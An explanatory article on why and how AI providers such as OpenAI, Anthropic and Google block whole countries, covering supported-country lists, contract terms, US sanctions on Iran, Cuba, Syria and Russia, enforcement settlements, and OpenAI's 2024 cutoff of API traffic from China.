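# How AI Companies Block Whole Countries: Sanctions, Export Controls and Company Policy

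## What it means for an AI company to block a country

Most of the strongest AI models run only on servers that their developers own or rent. People use them over the internet through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software call the model. Developers do not serve every country, sometimes because sanctions or export-control law forbids it and sometimes because they choose not to. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which make the leading American models, each publish a supported-country list. Any place not on a company's list is an unsupported region for that company.

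If a developer in Caracas writes a program that sends a question to an OpenAI model, the program gets back an error instead of an answer, because the request comes from a Venezuelan network address and Venezuela is not on OpenAI's list of supported countries. She would probably have seen the error sooner, since people in unsupported places get it when they try to sign up or to create an API key, the secret string that ties a request to an account, according to OpenAI's *Why can't I sign up due to "unsupported country"?* Customers who signed up in a supported country may also have trouble logging in while they travel in an unsupported one, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*.

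Her case is a provider-side block, in which the company that runs an AI service refuses to serve users from a given country. Her request leaves Venezuela freely, and OpenAI rejects it. In a state-side block, a government stops people in its own territory from reaching a foreign AI service, for instance by ordering network operators to drop the traffic. A user may not be able to tell which kind of block she has run into, though the difference affects whom she could petition. Mainland China has both, since the American companies decline to serve the country and the government also blocks foreign models.

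A company can block a hosted model in a particular country because every request goes to the company's machines, where it can be refused. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, can run the model on their own computer without sending the developer any requests. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of twenty ways to govern models while they are being used, therefore treats locally run models as a gap in any controls the big providers operate.

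### Three grounds, seldom stated

US sanctions, which the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers, can bar an American company from providing services to a whole country, or to particular people and firms wherever they are. Export controls, mainly the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), can require a company to get a licence before it releases a particular technology to a particular country or recipient, or for a particular use. The June 2026 order that took two of Anthropic's Claude models offline worldwide was an export control. A company may also have its own policy against making sales that the law allows.

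The companies' lists rarely show which ground applies to which country. OpenAI lists only the places it serves and doesn't explain why others are missing. Anthropic's list gives no reasons either. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) comes closest to an explanation. It describes certain regions as off limits "due to legal, regulatory, and security risks", which could cover all three grounds, but it doesn't link any country to a particular ground.

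The Wall Street Journal asked OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023 about the limits on access in Hong Kong, and neither commented, according to Marketing-Interactive. Caixin Global's *Google to Open Gemini to All Users in Hong Kong* (2026) also reported no public explanation from OpenAI or Anthropic, only the general belief that policy risk was a large part of the reason.

The law may not fully explain why OpenAI's list omits Syria. In *Request to Review and Enable OpenAI Services Access for Users in Syria*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user cited a US Treasury announcement of December 2025 that lifted the comprehensive trade embargo on the country, and asked the company to open its services there. OpenAI's list of June 2026 still omitted Syria. The company's lawyers may have been worried about a narrower restriction, or the company may not yet have reviewed Syria's status. It may also be over-compliance,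 which means refusing dealings that the law permits to avoid legal risk or the cost of checking. An outsider cannot tell from the list which explanation is correct.

### How a list becomes binding

A list of supported countries binds customers only through the contract they accept when they open an account. OpenAI's March 2023 terms, a copy of which is in the software licence catalogue ScanCode LicenseDB (2023), already restricted customers to "geographies currently supported by OpenAI". Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* similarly allow developers to use the service, or offer their own products built on it, only within an available region.

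Anthropic's version is the easiest to follow. A business that accepts Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* promises that it and its users will comply with the "Supported Regions Policy", a separate document that the contract incorporates by reference, which makes it part of the contract. Anthropic can therefore change the list of supported regions without renegotiating the contract. It promises in its *Trust & Compliance Center* to email customers when the policy changes. Changes to the terms normally take effect after 30 days, or immediately if they respond to a change in law. The same timing presumably applies to the list, since the policy is part of the terms.

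If Anthropic reasonably believes that a customer, or anyone using the customer's product, has broken the regional policy, it may suspend access to some or all of the service. It promises reasonable efforts to give written notice and to restore access once the customer has fixed the problem, but accepts no liability for losses during the suspension. A German firm that builds a chatbot on Claude therefore has to consider where the chatbot's users are, because the firm can lose access if they break the policy.

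A separate clause in the same contract, on exports and sanctions, bars customers from providing access to countries, people or uses where US or other applicable law prohibits it. The contract therefore distinguishes Anthropic's regional policy from sanctions law, although the list combines them, and someone can break the policy without violating sanctions. The remedies also differ. For an ordinary material breach, either side must give the other 30 days' notice and a chance to fix the breach before ending the contract, but Anthropic may end it immediately if it reasonably believes that serving the customer is illegal.

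Private users get less protection, at least in the written terms. Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), the company may suspend or close an account without notice if it believes the user has breached the terms, and a subscriber who loses an account for a violation gets no refund. Users also warrant that they are not in a country under US embargo or on a US list of restricted parties. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* are somewhat gentler. They commit the company to act "reasonably and objectively", to try in most cases to warn people in advance so that they can save their data, and to hear appeals. For businesses, OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement allowed the company to limit or suspend access when the law requires it or when a customer violates the agreement or the company's policies.

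Suspending an account is a much heavier measure than turning away a connection. Minfin's *Власники платних підписок ChatGPT втрачають доступ до акаунтів* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on a run of complaints from ChatGPT subscribers, keeps the two carefully apart. A person whose network address OpenAI's systems reject may get in from another network, while one whose account OpenAI has closed can lose the chat history and saved material along with the paid service. (OpenAI had not confirmed what lay behind those closures.)

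Many customers probably don't know that they have agreed to any of this. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compares the terms of five AI providers and finds them vague in places and subject to change at irregular intervals. It also notes that people tend not to read such documents. Many users probably first learn that there is a supported-country list from the error message.

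### Three lists compared

The table covers seven places that come up repeatedly in disputes over access. It is based on OpenAI's *Supported countries and territories*, Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* and Google's page of available regions for its developer website, AI Studio, and the Gemini API.

| Place | OpenAI API (June 2026) | Anthropic's Claude (April 2026) | Google's Gemini API and AI Studio (June 2026) |
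|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Hong Kong | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Russia | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Iran | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Cuba | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Syria | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Venezuela | Not listed | Not listed | Listed |

The developer in Caracas could therefore have used Gemini. All three companies are American and subject to the same sanctions and export rules, so Google's decision to list Venezuela suggests that no US law flatly forbids selling such a service there. This evidence is not conclusive, because the companies' products differ and a licence or exemption can depend on such differences. OpenAI and Anthropic may also judge the legal risk differently or have other reasons for their decisions.

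The lists differ more outside these seven places. Ethiopia, Libya, Mali, Nicaragua, Sudan and Yemen appear on OpenAI's and Google's lists but not on Anthropic's. Afghanistan and Myanmar appear only on OpenAI's. It seems unlikely that one body of law could produce three such different lists, so company judgement probably accounts for much of the difference. A company may also block only part of a country. OpenAI, for example, supports Ukraine "with certain exceptions".

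A company may also offer some products in a place missing from one of its lists, because each list covers particular products. Hong Kong is absent from Google's list for developers, yet on 16 March 2026 Google announced that it would open the Gemini web app to everyone in the city, Caixin Global reported. In July it added Gemini Spark, an AI agent, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Google makes Gemini Spark AI agent available to Hongkongers*, a summary of a South China Morning Post article. Google also has an alternative for developers. When Debbie_Lum asked on Google's developer forum why AI Studio would not open, in *Is Hong Kong workspace account being discriminated for using AI?*, she was told that the city was not a supported region and that she should try Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for businesses, which carries the same models.

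In November 2026, OpenAI let a reseller offer Hong Kong firms advertising space in ChatGPT, which they can use to reach users in other markets. But OpenAI noted in *ChatGPT Ads increases its market presence in 44 countries* that neither ChatGPT nor its models are available to users in Hong Kong.

### What a rule can test, and on what evidence

A supported-country list restricts access by the user's location. This is the most common kind of rule, but a company or government can also restrict access by the user's nationality or by who owns the customer. These rules can easily give different results for the same customer. An Iranian student in Toronto passes a location test but might fail a nationality test. A Chinese group's subsidiary in Singapore passes a location test, since Singapore is on all three lists, but fails an ownership test.

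Cases like the Singapore one are common enough to have caused a public dispute. OpenAI and Google confirmed to the Financial Times that they had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms*. The sales were legal because the export controls in force applied to particular entities and locations, and Singapore was not one of them. OpenAI defended its position by saying "we don't think nationality alone should decide access", evidently referring to the nationality of a company's owners. Anthropic turns such customers away. Since September 2025, it has excluded any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions.

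Rules based on location are much easier to apply than rules based on nationality or ownership, because every request carries evidence of where it came from, while a provider has to ask for proof of the other two. That alone would explain much of the industry's preference for lists of countries.

Every connection carries a **network address**, which a company receives without having to ask the user for it. Commercial databases match addresses to countries well enough for most purposes, but they locate the machine or network that made the connection. The person may be somewhere else, as routinely happens when an employer sends all its staff's traffic through head office. Google tells users of Colab, a service that runs a customer's code on a remote Google machine, that it applies regional restrictions according to where that machine is, not where the user is. A copy of the documentation kept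 by Tech Dev Notes (2026) shows the notice still in place in June 2026. Legitimate customers can also be affected by mistakes. OpenAI warns that people who have connected from an unsupported region may still see the error after they return to a supported one. An address also doesn't show a person's citizenship or who owns their employer.

The country code in a **phone number** shows which country's telephone system issued it, and a provider can check that the user controls the number by texting a code to it. The number is weak evidence of where the user lives, since emigrants and students abroad often keep their old numbers for years, and even weaker evidence of where the user is today.

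**Payment details** are stronger evidence, because a bank has usually checked its customer before issuing a card. The provider can see the card's country of issue and compare it with the billing address. Anthropic keeps a list of supported billing locations and, when a card fails, tells the customer to make sure that the card's country matches the billing address. OpenAI goes further and blocks people who pay by a method from outside its supported countries, wherever they are. Such a rule blocks a Russian émigré in Belgrade who has only a Moscow bank card, even though Serbia is on OpenAI's list. Free accounts have no payment details to check, and a company card reveals little about the employee using the account.

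Only an **identity document** is direct evidence of nationality. A passport is good evidence of citizenship, but it doesn't reveal a second citizenship that the holder hides, or show where the holder is on a given day. Identity checks are also poorly suited to APIs. Ansari observes that a cloud company renting out machines for a long training run deals with a few large, identifiable customers, whereas a company answering API calls receives a great many small requests, many of them written by other programs. Even if the company checks the account holder's passport, a request may come from any of the thousands of people who use the account holder's app.

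To check ownership, a provider has to use **corporate records**: company registers, annual reports, and whatever the customer supplies on request. Anthropic's commercial terms require customers to cooperate with reasonable requests to verify their identity and their use of the service. A register will normally show where a company was founded and who its directors are. Shareholders can be harder to identify because some jurisdictions do not publish them, and because indirect ownership can run through holding companies in several countries, each with its own register. Even a complete chain of shareholdings may not show who controls the company. Anthropic's rule covers organisations whose ownership structure leaves them under "control" from an unsupported region, and gives majority ownership as one example. A founder with 30% of the shares and most of the votes may have as much control as a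 majority owner, but the shareholding percentage alone would not show this.

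## Iran, Cuba, Syria and Russia: what US sanctions require of AI providers

Whether an AI company must block users in Iran, Cuba, Syria or Russia depends on US sanctions law, which treats the four countries quite differently, even though OpenAI, Anthropic and Google leave all of them off their lists of supported countries for developers. The United States has embargoes on Iran and Cuba, which forbid nearly all trade and services with them unless an exemption or a licence applies. It had one on Syria until 2025. Its broad sanctions on Russia cover particular people, banks, regions and kinds of business but leave other dealings legal.

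### How an embargo reaches a chatbot

The main rule for Iran is section 560.204 of title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It prohibits the "exportation, reexportation, sale, or supply" of goods, technology or services to Iran or its government, whether from the United States or by a US person anywhere. The eCFR, the government's online edition of the Code, has the current text under *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations*.

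If a student in Tehran asks an American company's chatbot a question, the company, which is a US person, performs a service for her by running the model. Section 560.410, as reproduced on the trade-rules site CustomsMobile, extends the ban to services whose benefit someone receives in Iran, even if the machines are in Virginia. There is no general exception for gifts, so the ban covers free accounts as well as paid ones. The company breaks the law by answering her unless an exemption or licence covers the exchange.

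The ban also covers supply to someone in a third country if the American seller knows, or has reason to know, that the service is intended specifically for Iran. Supplying a Dubai reseller that advertises model access to Iranians would clearly be banned. US persons may not finance or facilitate a foreign company's deal that they could not legally make themselves. A separate section restricts foreign companies that US persons own or control, so an American developer can't serve Iran through an Irish subsidiary.

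Developers with no American connection used to face less sanctions risk. On 24 August 2026, the US Treasury gave itself the power to sanction anyone it finds to operate in the technology sector of Iran's economy, even if their business has no link to the United States, according to Mondaq's *US Government Announces New Iran Sanctions Measures*. OFAC had not yet defined that sector, so a French or Chinese AI company with a large Iranian customer could not be sure it was outside it.

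The Cuban embargo is older, and its regulations rest on the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917. They cover dealings with Cuban nationals as well as with Cuba, although Cubans who have settled permanently elsewhere are mostly exempt. Since 30 September 2026, a second set of Cuba regulations has targeted people and companies that the government singles out for blocking. Mondaq's *OFAC Expands Cuba Sanctions And Updates Iran Sanctions* warns that a permission under one set does not normally count under the other, so a provider has to check both.

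### What a violation costs

Civil liability does not depend on fault. A company can owe a penalty for serving someone in Iran even if it did not know she was there, as Friling Law's *OFAC Enforcement* (2026) explains. Criminal liability requires wilfulness and carries a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

The maximum civil penalty for each Iran violation is $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. OFAC moved its penalty rules into a single set of regulations in September 2026 but kept that figure, according to Mondaq's *OFAC Creates Unified Sanctions Penalties Regulations*. The amount normally rises each January with inflation, but the White House budget office cancelled the 2026 increase because a lapse in government funding left the October 2025 price index unpublished (OMB, *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments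 for 2026*). The maximum under the older Cuba statute is $111,308 per violation (OFAC, 2025).

Few companies pay close to the maximum. OFAC first decides whether the case is egregious, looking mainly at whether the company acted wilfully or recklessly, what its managers knew, and how much it undermined the purpose of the sanctions. For an ordinary case that the company reported itself, the starting figure is half the value of the transaction, up to $188,850. If the company didn't report itself, OFAC uses a scale in its enforcement guidelines that starts at $1,000 for transactions worth less than $1,000. In an egregious case, the starting figure can be as high as the statutory maximum, or half that if the company reported itself. OFAC then adjusts the figure for the company's size, compliance programme, cooperation and what it has done to fix the problem.

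Under these rules, the penalty for a $20 monthly AI subscription would start at $1,000, or fifty times its price, in an ordinary case that the company did not report. It is unclear whether OFAC would count each account, each payment or each message as a violation. Companies must also keep the relevant records for ten years, up from five (Willkie, *OFAC amends Reporting, Procedures and Penalties Regulations*, 2025), so a mistake can be discovered long after the account has closed.

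OFAC has shown that it will pursue people who sell expertise to Iran's software industry. In September 2026, an individual agreed to pay $1,427,230 for advising one of the country's leading software companies, according to OFAC's *Iran-related and Counter Terrorism Designations* (2026). The person had also received Iranian dividends in US accounts and bought property in Iran. OFAC considered the case egregious, and nobody had reported it voluntarily.

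### Four companies that had the evidence

Technology companies learned to screen by IP address largely from settlements between 2020 and 2023. The figures below come from OFAC's enforcement releases. OFAC calls the violations "apparent" because the cases ended in settlements.

| Company and date | Apparent violations | Users' locations | Paid to OFAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BitGo, December 2020 | 183 | Crimea, Cuba, Iran, Sudan, Syria | $98,830 |
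| BitPay, February 2021 | 2,102 | Crimea, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan, Syria | $507,375 |
| SAP, April 2021 | 190 | Iran | $2,132,174 |
| Microsoft, April 2023 | 1,339 | Mostly Russia and Crimea, some in Cuba, Iran and Syria | $2,980,266 |

BitGo, a Californian company, provided digital wallets for cryptocurrency. It logged customers' IP addresses for account security but never checked them against the list of embargoed places. Until April 2018, a customer could open an account with just a name and an email address. After that, BitGo asked new customers which country they were in but did not verify their answers. The 183 transactions were worth about $9,100 in total. The penalty calculation started at $1,000 per transaction, or $183,000, and BitGo paid a little over half of that after it began blocking IP addresses and hired a compliance officer.

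BitPay's case is the closest to an AI company's API business. BitPay processed cryptocurrency payments for online merchants and checked the merchants, but not their shoppers, against sanctions lists. The invoices often contained the shoppers' names and addresses and, from late 2017, their IP addresses. An AI developer is in a similar position when another company builds an app on its model. If the app passes along details of its users, the developer may have reason to know where they are, but it has much less information about their location if it sees only the app's server.

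Internal audits from 2006 onwards found that SAP, the German business-software company, was not checking the network addresses of people who downloaded its software. SAP did not fix this until 2015. Some of the software reached Iran through SAP's resellers in other countries. Several American cloud companies that SAP had bought also let customers' employees log in from Iran, and SAP had left those companies to run themselves even though it knew their sanctions controls were weak. SAP reported the violations voluntarily. Its settlements with the Treasury, Commerce and Justice departments cost it more than $8 million in total.

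Microsoft often did not know who its customers were because it sold software licences through resellers, some of which gave it incomplete information about the final buyers. Its screening also missed names written in Cyrillic and subsidiaries of sanctioned companies. US law also blocks a company if blocked owners hold at least half of it. Some employees in Russia appear to have helped customers get round the checks. Microsoft reported itself too, and it paid half of the starting figure.

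Mondaq's *OFAC Year-in-Review 2021 Part II* described a rise in cases against sellers of virtual goods and services, many of which had not known that their users were in embargoed places, and concluded that ignorance was no defence. That is correct about liability, but it slightly overstates how ignorant the companies were. BitGo, BitPay and SAP already held the location data, or had been warned that they should collect it, and did not act. Their cases are weaker evidence of how OFAC would treat a provider that screened carefully but still let in an Iranian whose virtual private network (VPN) gave her connection an address in another country.

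In October 2021 guidance for cryptocurrency companies, OFAC went beyond simple IP address checks and recommended tools that recognise known VPN addresses and flag implausible login patterns. The guidance does not bind AI companies, but a lawyer advising an AI developer would probably read it because it is a good indication of what OFAC considers a serious compliance programme.

### What the law lets through

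Congress has barred the government from using the Iran sanctions to restrict exports of information, "whether commercial or otherwise, regardless of format or medium of transmission". Under this exemption for informational materials, an American publisher can sell novels and newspapers to readers in Tehran without government permission.

The exemption for informational materials may not cover a chatbot's answers. OFAC's regulation excludes material "not fully created and in existence" at the date of the transaction, and a chatbot writes its answer only after the user has asked for it. The exemption also does not cover the export of software that is subject to US export controls. A neighbouring licence for publishers similarly excludes individualised or customised services, even when the provider delivers them as informational materials. An answer to a student's question about her own essay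 is clearly individualised.

A company might win in court if it challenged OFAC's limit about material not yet in existence. That limit is OFAC's own reading of the statute, and since 2024 federal courts have no longer had to defer to an agency's reading. In 2020, two federal judges also blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok, partly because Congress had barred the President from regulating informational materials even indirectly. But a company would have to risk penalties to bring a test case, and for most developers the Iranian market is hardly worth that risk.

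The more practical route is a general licence, a published permission that anyone who meets its conditions can use without applying. In 2024 OFAC retired Iran General License D-2 and moved its contents, with some changes, into section 560.540 of the regulations, though people still refer to D-2. OFAC's *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations* (2024) gives the history. In 2010 OFAC allowed free services for personal communication over the internet. It added paid services in 2013, in General License D, and clarified and extended the terms in 2014. D-2, issued in September 2022 during the protests over the death of Mahsa Amini in police custody, dropped the requirement that communications be "personal" and added many newer kinds of service. The U.S. Treasury said the aim was to help Iranians counter their government's surveillance and censorship.

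Section 560.540 now permits services "incident to the exchange of communications over the internet", such as chat and email, social media, collaboration platforms, e-learning platforms, online games, automated translation and web maps. It also permits cloud services that support any of these or anything else the Iran rules allow. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2022) pointed out that this includes cloud services for news sites that fall under the informational-materials exemption. The section doesn't permit web hosting for commercial companies in Iran, and the Iranian government may receive only services that are publicly available and free.

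The licence in section 560.540 seems to remain in force despite the sharp turn in US policy in 2026. OFAC's *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations* (2026) suspended five other general licences on 24 August, covering matters such as academic exchanges, conferences and personal remittances. OFAC guidance lists several aviation licences that were suspended on 8 September. Neither group includes section 560.540, and Legal 500's early November overview, *Treasury Conducting “Operation Economic Outcast” To Financially Isolate Iran* (2026), mentions no further suspensions.

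A provider might still hesitate to build a business on such a licence. OFAC suspended the remittance licence, which had been in place since 2012, only weeks after the United States and Iran signed a memorandum that raised the prospect of sanctions relief, according to Steptoe's *Treasury Launches New Broad Iran Sanctions Initiative and Expands Secondary Sanctions Risk*. Users of the suspended licences had about two weeks to wind down.

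Cuba has a comparable permission, which OFAC rewrote in May 2024 to cover much the same internet services, including cloud services. Legal 500's *September 2026 U.S. Sanctions Roundup* (2026) reports that OFAC withdrew permissions for certain bank transfers, group travel and professional meetings when it tightened the Cuba rules in September 2026, but does not report any change to internet services. So a developer that excludes Cuba can't justify the decision simply by citing the embargo either.

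### A student in Tehran

Can an American company legally give the student in Tehran an account if it knows where she is, she is a private person on no sanctions list, and she wants help with her coursework?

A free chatbot account is probably the easiest to defend, but its legal status isn't settled. Section 560.540 doesn't name chatbots. The argument for permission is that it does list translation and e-learning platforms, and a chatbot can serve as both. It also lists web maps, which people don't use to exchange messages, and this suggests that OFAC reads "communications" broadly. The argument against is that these are all examples of services incident to communication, and a student who has a model solve her equations isn't communicating with anybody. A product confined to translation looks safe, and one built for tutoring looks reasonably safe. A general assistant that also writes code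 and analyses data is much harder to fit within the section.

If section 560.540 does not cover the chatbot, offering it for free violates the embargo just as selling it would.

A **paid account** raises the same question about the service and another about payment. The licence covers services that charge a fee. American banks may process a payment from a user in Tehran, but they may not debit or credit an Iranian account, so the money has to go through a bank in a third country. Iranian bank cards don't work on the international card networks, so in practice she would need a relative abroad with a card. The company would then see a payment from Canada or Germany for an account used in Tehran, the kind of mismatch its fraud systems are meant to catch.

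It also matters who the buyer is. If her university is a state institution and pays for the account, the customer is probably the Government of Iran, which is allowed only the free version. The regulations appear to confirm this, because the licence for publishers has an exception so that academic institutions do not count as the government, but section 560.540 has no such exception.

**API access** is the hardest of the three to justify because the API is a general tool for building things. If she builds a messaging app with automatic translation, the API is a cloud service that supports a permitted service. In its published guidance, OFAC (2024) also treats software development tools as covered when Iranians use them to write apps that counter censorship or surveillance. But if she builds a program that forecasts share prices for a local broker, it is hard to see what communication the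 API supports. The company usually can't tell what she is building without reading her traffic or asking her.

OFAC may also be more cautious about computing power than about chat. When it moved the licence into the regulations in 2024, it announced a limit on how powerful laptops and tablets exported to Iran may be, because it feared that someone might link many of them into a more powerful machine. That limit applies to hardware, but a lawyer could cite it as a sign that OFAC did not mean the communications licence to authorise large amounts of computation.

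If a company is unsure whether a general licence applies, it can ask OFAC for a specific one, which allows a named applicant to carry out a described activity. Section 560.540 lets OFAC consider these applications case by case, and OFAC's guidance has encouraged companies to apply where the work supports internet freedom in Iran. But since 10 September 2026, OFAC has presumed that it will refuse Iran applications, except where the law requires otherwise or in circumstances such as a risk to life. An AI company that wants certainty about the student would therefore probably not get it by applying for a specific licence now.

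### GitHub asked for permission

One large American provider, GitHub, did apply for a license when it was possible to do so. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, hosts software projects. In July 2019 it restricted accounts in Iran, Syria, Crimea, Cuba and North Korea. Developers there could still use public projects, but they lost access to private ones and to paid services. Some learned of the restrictions only when they were locked out of their own code. Hamed Saeedi, a developer in Iran, complained publicly that GitHub had given him no warning and no chance to download his data. Nat Friedman, then GitHub's chief executive, replied that the company was doing no more than US law required, and that the restrictions were based on location, not nationality.

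The licence in force at the time makes that defence plausible, but it covered only personal communications, and a private project at a software company is hard to describe as personal. GitHub spent about two years arguing to OFAC that programmers' access to the site served the American policy of promoting the free flow of information. In January 2021 it announced that it had a licence to offer all its cloud services, free and paid, to individuals and organisations in Iran.

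OFAC's general rule later moved in the same direction. The 2022 version of the licence dropped the word "personal" and listed "collaboration platforms", which describes GitHub fairly well. GitHub's success shows that a patient company could get permission to serve an embargoed country under a willing administration, but not that OpenAI or Anthropic would have got the same answer. A site where people publish and discuss code fits a policy of open communication better than a general-purpose model does, and OFAC might well have worried about who else in Iran would use the model. Neither company has said publicly whether it applied.

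### Russia: a partial ban and a complete block

Russia is a better test of whether companies follow the law, because US sanctions allow so much business there. The United States has blocked thousands of Russian people and companies, including most of the biggest banks, and it embargoes Crimea and the occupied parts of Donetsk and Luhansk. But it has never embargoed Russia as a whole, so a person in Novosibirsk who is not on a sanctions list may lawfully buy many American services.

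The measure that comes closest to AI dates from June 2024, when OFAC prohibited US persons from providing anyone in Russia with IT consultancy and design services. It also prohibited support and cloud services for design and manufacturing software and for enterprise management software, such as programs for accounting, customer records and supply chains. The ban took effect on 12 September 2024, and the Commerce Department restricted exports of the same kinds of software at about the same time.

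An AI provider could break these rules. If a Russian retailer used an American model inside its customer-records system, the provider might be supplying a cloud service for enterprise software. A cautious lawyer might also worry about a model that designs and writes a complete application for a Russian company, since a human contractor who did that would be providing design services. But explaining the subjunctive to a schoolteacher is very different from either of these services. In 2022, OFAC also issued a general licence, similar to the Iran licence, that allows services incident to internet communications with Russia.

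The timing also suggests that OFAC's 2024 restrictions on IT services did not cause the block. ChatGPT was already unavailable in Russia when OpenAI launched it in November 2022, about a year and a half before OFAC announced the restrictions. They may have given OpenAI another reason to stay out.

Companies also have other, partly legal reasons to block all of Russia. Visa and Mastercard suspended their Russian operations in March 2022, so most Russians have no ordinary way to pay an American company. Many potential business customers are on a sanctions list or owned by someone who is. Crimea is also hard to block separately because its internet traffic runs largely through Russian networks, so a provider that opened Russia while blocking Crimea would depend on accurate location data around a disputed border. Blocking the whole country avoids these problems. That seems a reasonable business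 decision, but it goes well beyond what the sanctions require, at least for private users.

The law may have become stricter since then. Willkie reported in late September 2026 that President Trump had signed a new bill on Russia and Iran sanctions, but that bill can't explain exclusions that had already been in place for years.

### Syria: the embargo ended and the lists stayed the same

The legal reason to block Syria largely disappeared in 2025. President Trump signed an order on 30 June that ended the main sanctions programme, and by September OFAC had removed the corresponding regulations. Thompson Hine's *OFAC Amends Remaining Syria-Related Sanctions Regulations* (2025) explains that sanctions continued against people connected with war crimes, human rights abuses and drug trafficking under the government of Bashar al-Assad. Because these sanctions apply to particular people, a company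 can comply by checking its customers' names, which it has to do in every country anyway.

The embargo on Syria ended some months before the December 2025 announcement that the Syrian user cited when asking OpenAI to open its services. In December, Congress repealed the Caesar Act, which had exposed foreign companies to sanctions for doing business with the Assad government.

Yet Syria was still missing from all three AI developers' lists in the spring and early summer of 2026, nine months to a year after the main sanctions programme ended.

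In September 2025, GitHub announced that it was widening access for developers in Syria, citing the new US trade rules. An American cloud company could therefore review the same rule changes that AI providers faced and act on them within about ten weeks of the President's order.

The developers had some reason to be cautious at first. Syria was still on the US list of state sponsors of terrorism, which restricted financial dealings with its government and kept some export controls in place. Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham, which had led the overthrow of Assad, was still under sanctions, and its members held posts in the new government. OFAC had addressed this with a general licence, which it could withdraw.

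Neither ground has applied since 24 August 2026, when the State Department took Syria off the terrorism list and ended the group's terrorist designation. OFAC then revoked the general licence because it was no longer needed. Mr. Sanctions' *August 24, 2026* (2026), a compliance blog, reproduces the Treasury's notice of these changes. All three lists are older than the changes. A list from 2027 that still leaves out Syria would be much harder to explain by sanctions.

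### Are the companies over-complying?

Critics of sanctions have long complained that companies refuse far more business than the law forbids. Alena Douhan, then the UN special rapporteur on unilateral coercive measures, discussed this over-compliance in a 2022 report to the Human Rights Council. Users make the same complaint. In *Hello, I'm from Iran*, a post on the forum of the games company Electronic Arts, a player quoted the Treasury's announcement of General License D-2 to argue against the company's block. OFAC's list of permitted services explicitly includes online games, which supports the player's argument.

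The AI developers have not defended their lists in public. Companies facing this charge usually answer that the customers are few and poor, that each one has to be checked, and that a mistake can be expensive. This argument has some merit. A lawful customer with a $20 monthly subscription brings in $240 a year. If a customer turns out to be unlawful, and OFAC counts each monthly payment as a violation that the company failed to report, the starting penalty for the year is $12,000. One such customer in fifty would wipe out the year's revenue from all fifty, even before legal fees.

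Actual penalties have been smaller than that calculation suggests. BitGo paid about half of its starting figure and BitPay less than a quarter. OFAC's twenty public enforcement actions in 2021 brought in $20.8 million across all industries, which would be a minor expense for any of the leading AI developers. The law also does not always require perfect knowledge. Under OFAC's guidance, cloud companies can rely on the Iran licence when their non-Iranian customers serve people in Iran, provided that the cloud companies do reasonable checks on the information they have in the ordinary course of business. The larger burdens are probably the legal staff, bad publicity if an Iranian military unit turned up among the users, and trouble with banks, which have their own sanctions concerns.

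The defence also can't explain why the companies refuse users who would need hardly any individual checks. A free translation tool for Iranians would involve no payments, and even the Iranian government may lawfully use a free public service of the permitted kinds. The developer would still have to exclude blocked persons and prevent a few forbidden uses, but it would not have to investigate every user.

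In late 2026, AI companies have a fairly good case for not serving Iran. The permission for chatbots is uncertain, OFAC's default is to refuse individual licences, and the government has suspended other permissions with two weeks' notice. The case was weaker between 2022 and the summer of 2026, when OFAC was inviting companies to apply for licences.

US sanctions only partly explain why AI providers block Russia. The block on business customers follows the sanctions fairly closely, given how many Russian companies are sanctioned and what the 2024 rules cover. Blocking private users is the providers' own decision, and the payment problem doesn't explain it, because a free account doesn't require a card.

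The cost of complying with sanctions is a weaker reason to block Syria than to block Iran, Cuba or Russia. Since the embargo on Syria ended, a provider there has had to screen for people on a sanctions list, as it does in Jordan and Lebanon, both of which OpenAI serves.

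## OpenAI's cutoff of API access from China in July 2024

OpenAI has never offered its services in mainland China. Sanctions don't explain this, because the United States has no embargo on the country. ChatGPT was unavailable in mainland China and Hong Kong when it launched in November 2022, and the Chinese government also blocked it. Many Chinese start-ups still built products on OpenAI's models through the API. In June 2024 OpenAI warned that it would block this access, and it began doing so on 9 July.

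### How developers in China reached the API

OpenAI blocked some connections before 2024. In *API geo blocked in particular countries?*, a thread on the company's forum that seems to be older than the 2024 warning, one user tested an API key through a VPN in Hong Kong and found that it failed. A user in the city confirmed that OpenAI was blocking access, not the local or Chinese government. Another asked why they didn't send the request from a server in a different country.

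*Tech war*, Chen's report for the South China Morning Post, describes how developers in mainland China used proxies and outbound servers to get round OpenAI's restriction. For example, a company in Shenzhen could rent a server in Singapore and have its app send every question there. The server would pass the question to OpenAI, which would see a request from Singapore. The company's customers in China could then use the app without a VPN. Some Chinese companies ran such services for other businesses, according to heise online's *OpenAI warns Chinese*.

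The Batch's *OpenAI Blocks China, Tests for Human-Level Models, Music Industry Sues AI Startups*, citing the Chinese newspaper Securities Times, reports that OpenAI blocked requests when it detected a VPN or a similar workaround, but enforced its limits on access from China lightly. Some Chinese users had reported account bans as early as April 2023. But the start-ups were also paying customers, as an industry insider pointed out to Chen, so OpenAI had a financial reason not to enforce its limits strictly.

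### An email that named no country

OpenAI sent the warnings on 24 June 2024. Slashdot's *OpenAI To Pull Plug on 'Unsupported' Nations Like China From July 9* quotes the text, which told each recipient that their organisation had "API traffic from a region that OpenAI does not currently support". OpenAI would take "additional measures" to block such traffic from 9 July, which gave customers 15 days to change their software. Anyone who wanted to continue would have to use the service from a supported region.

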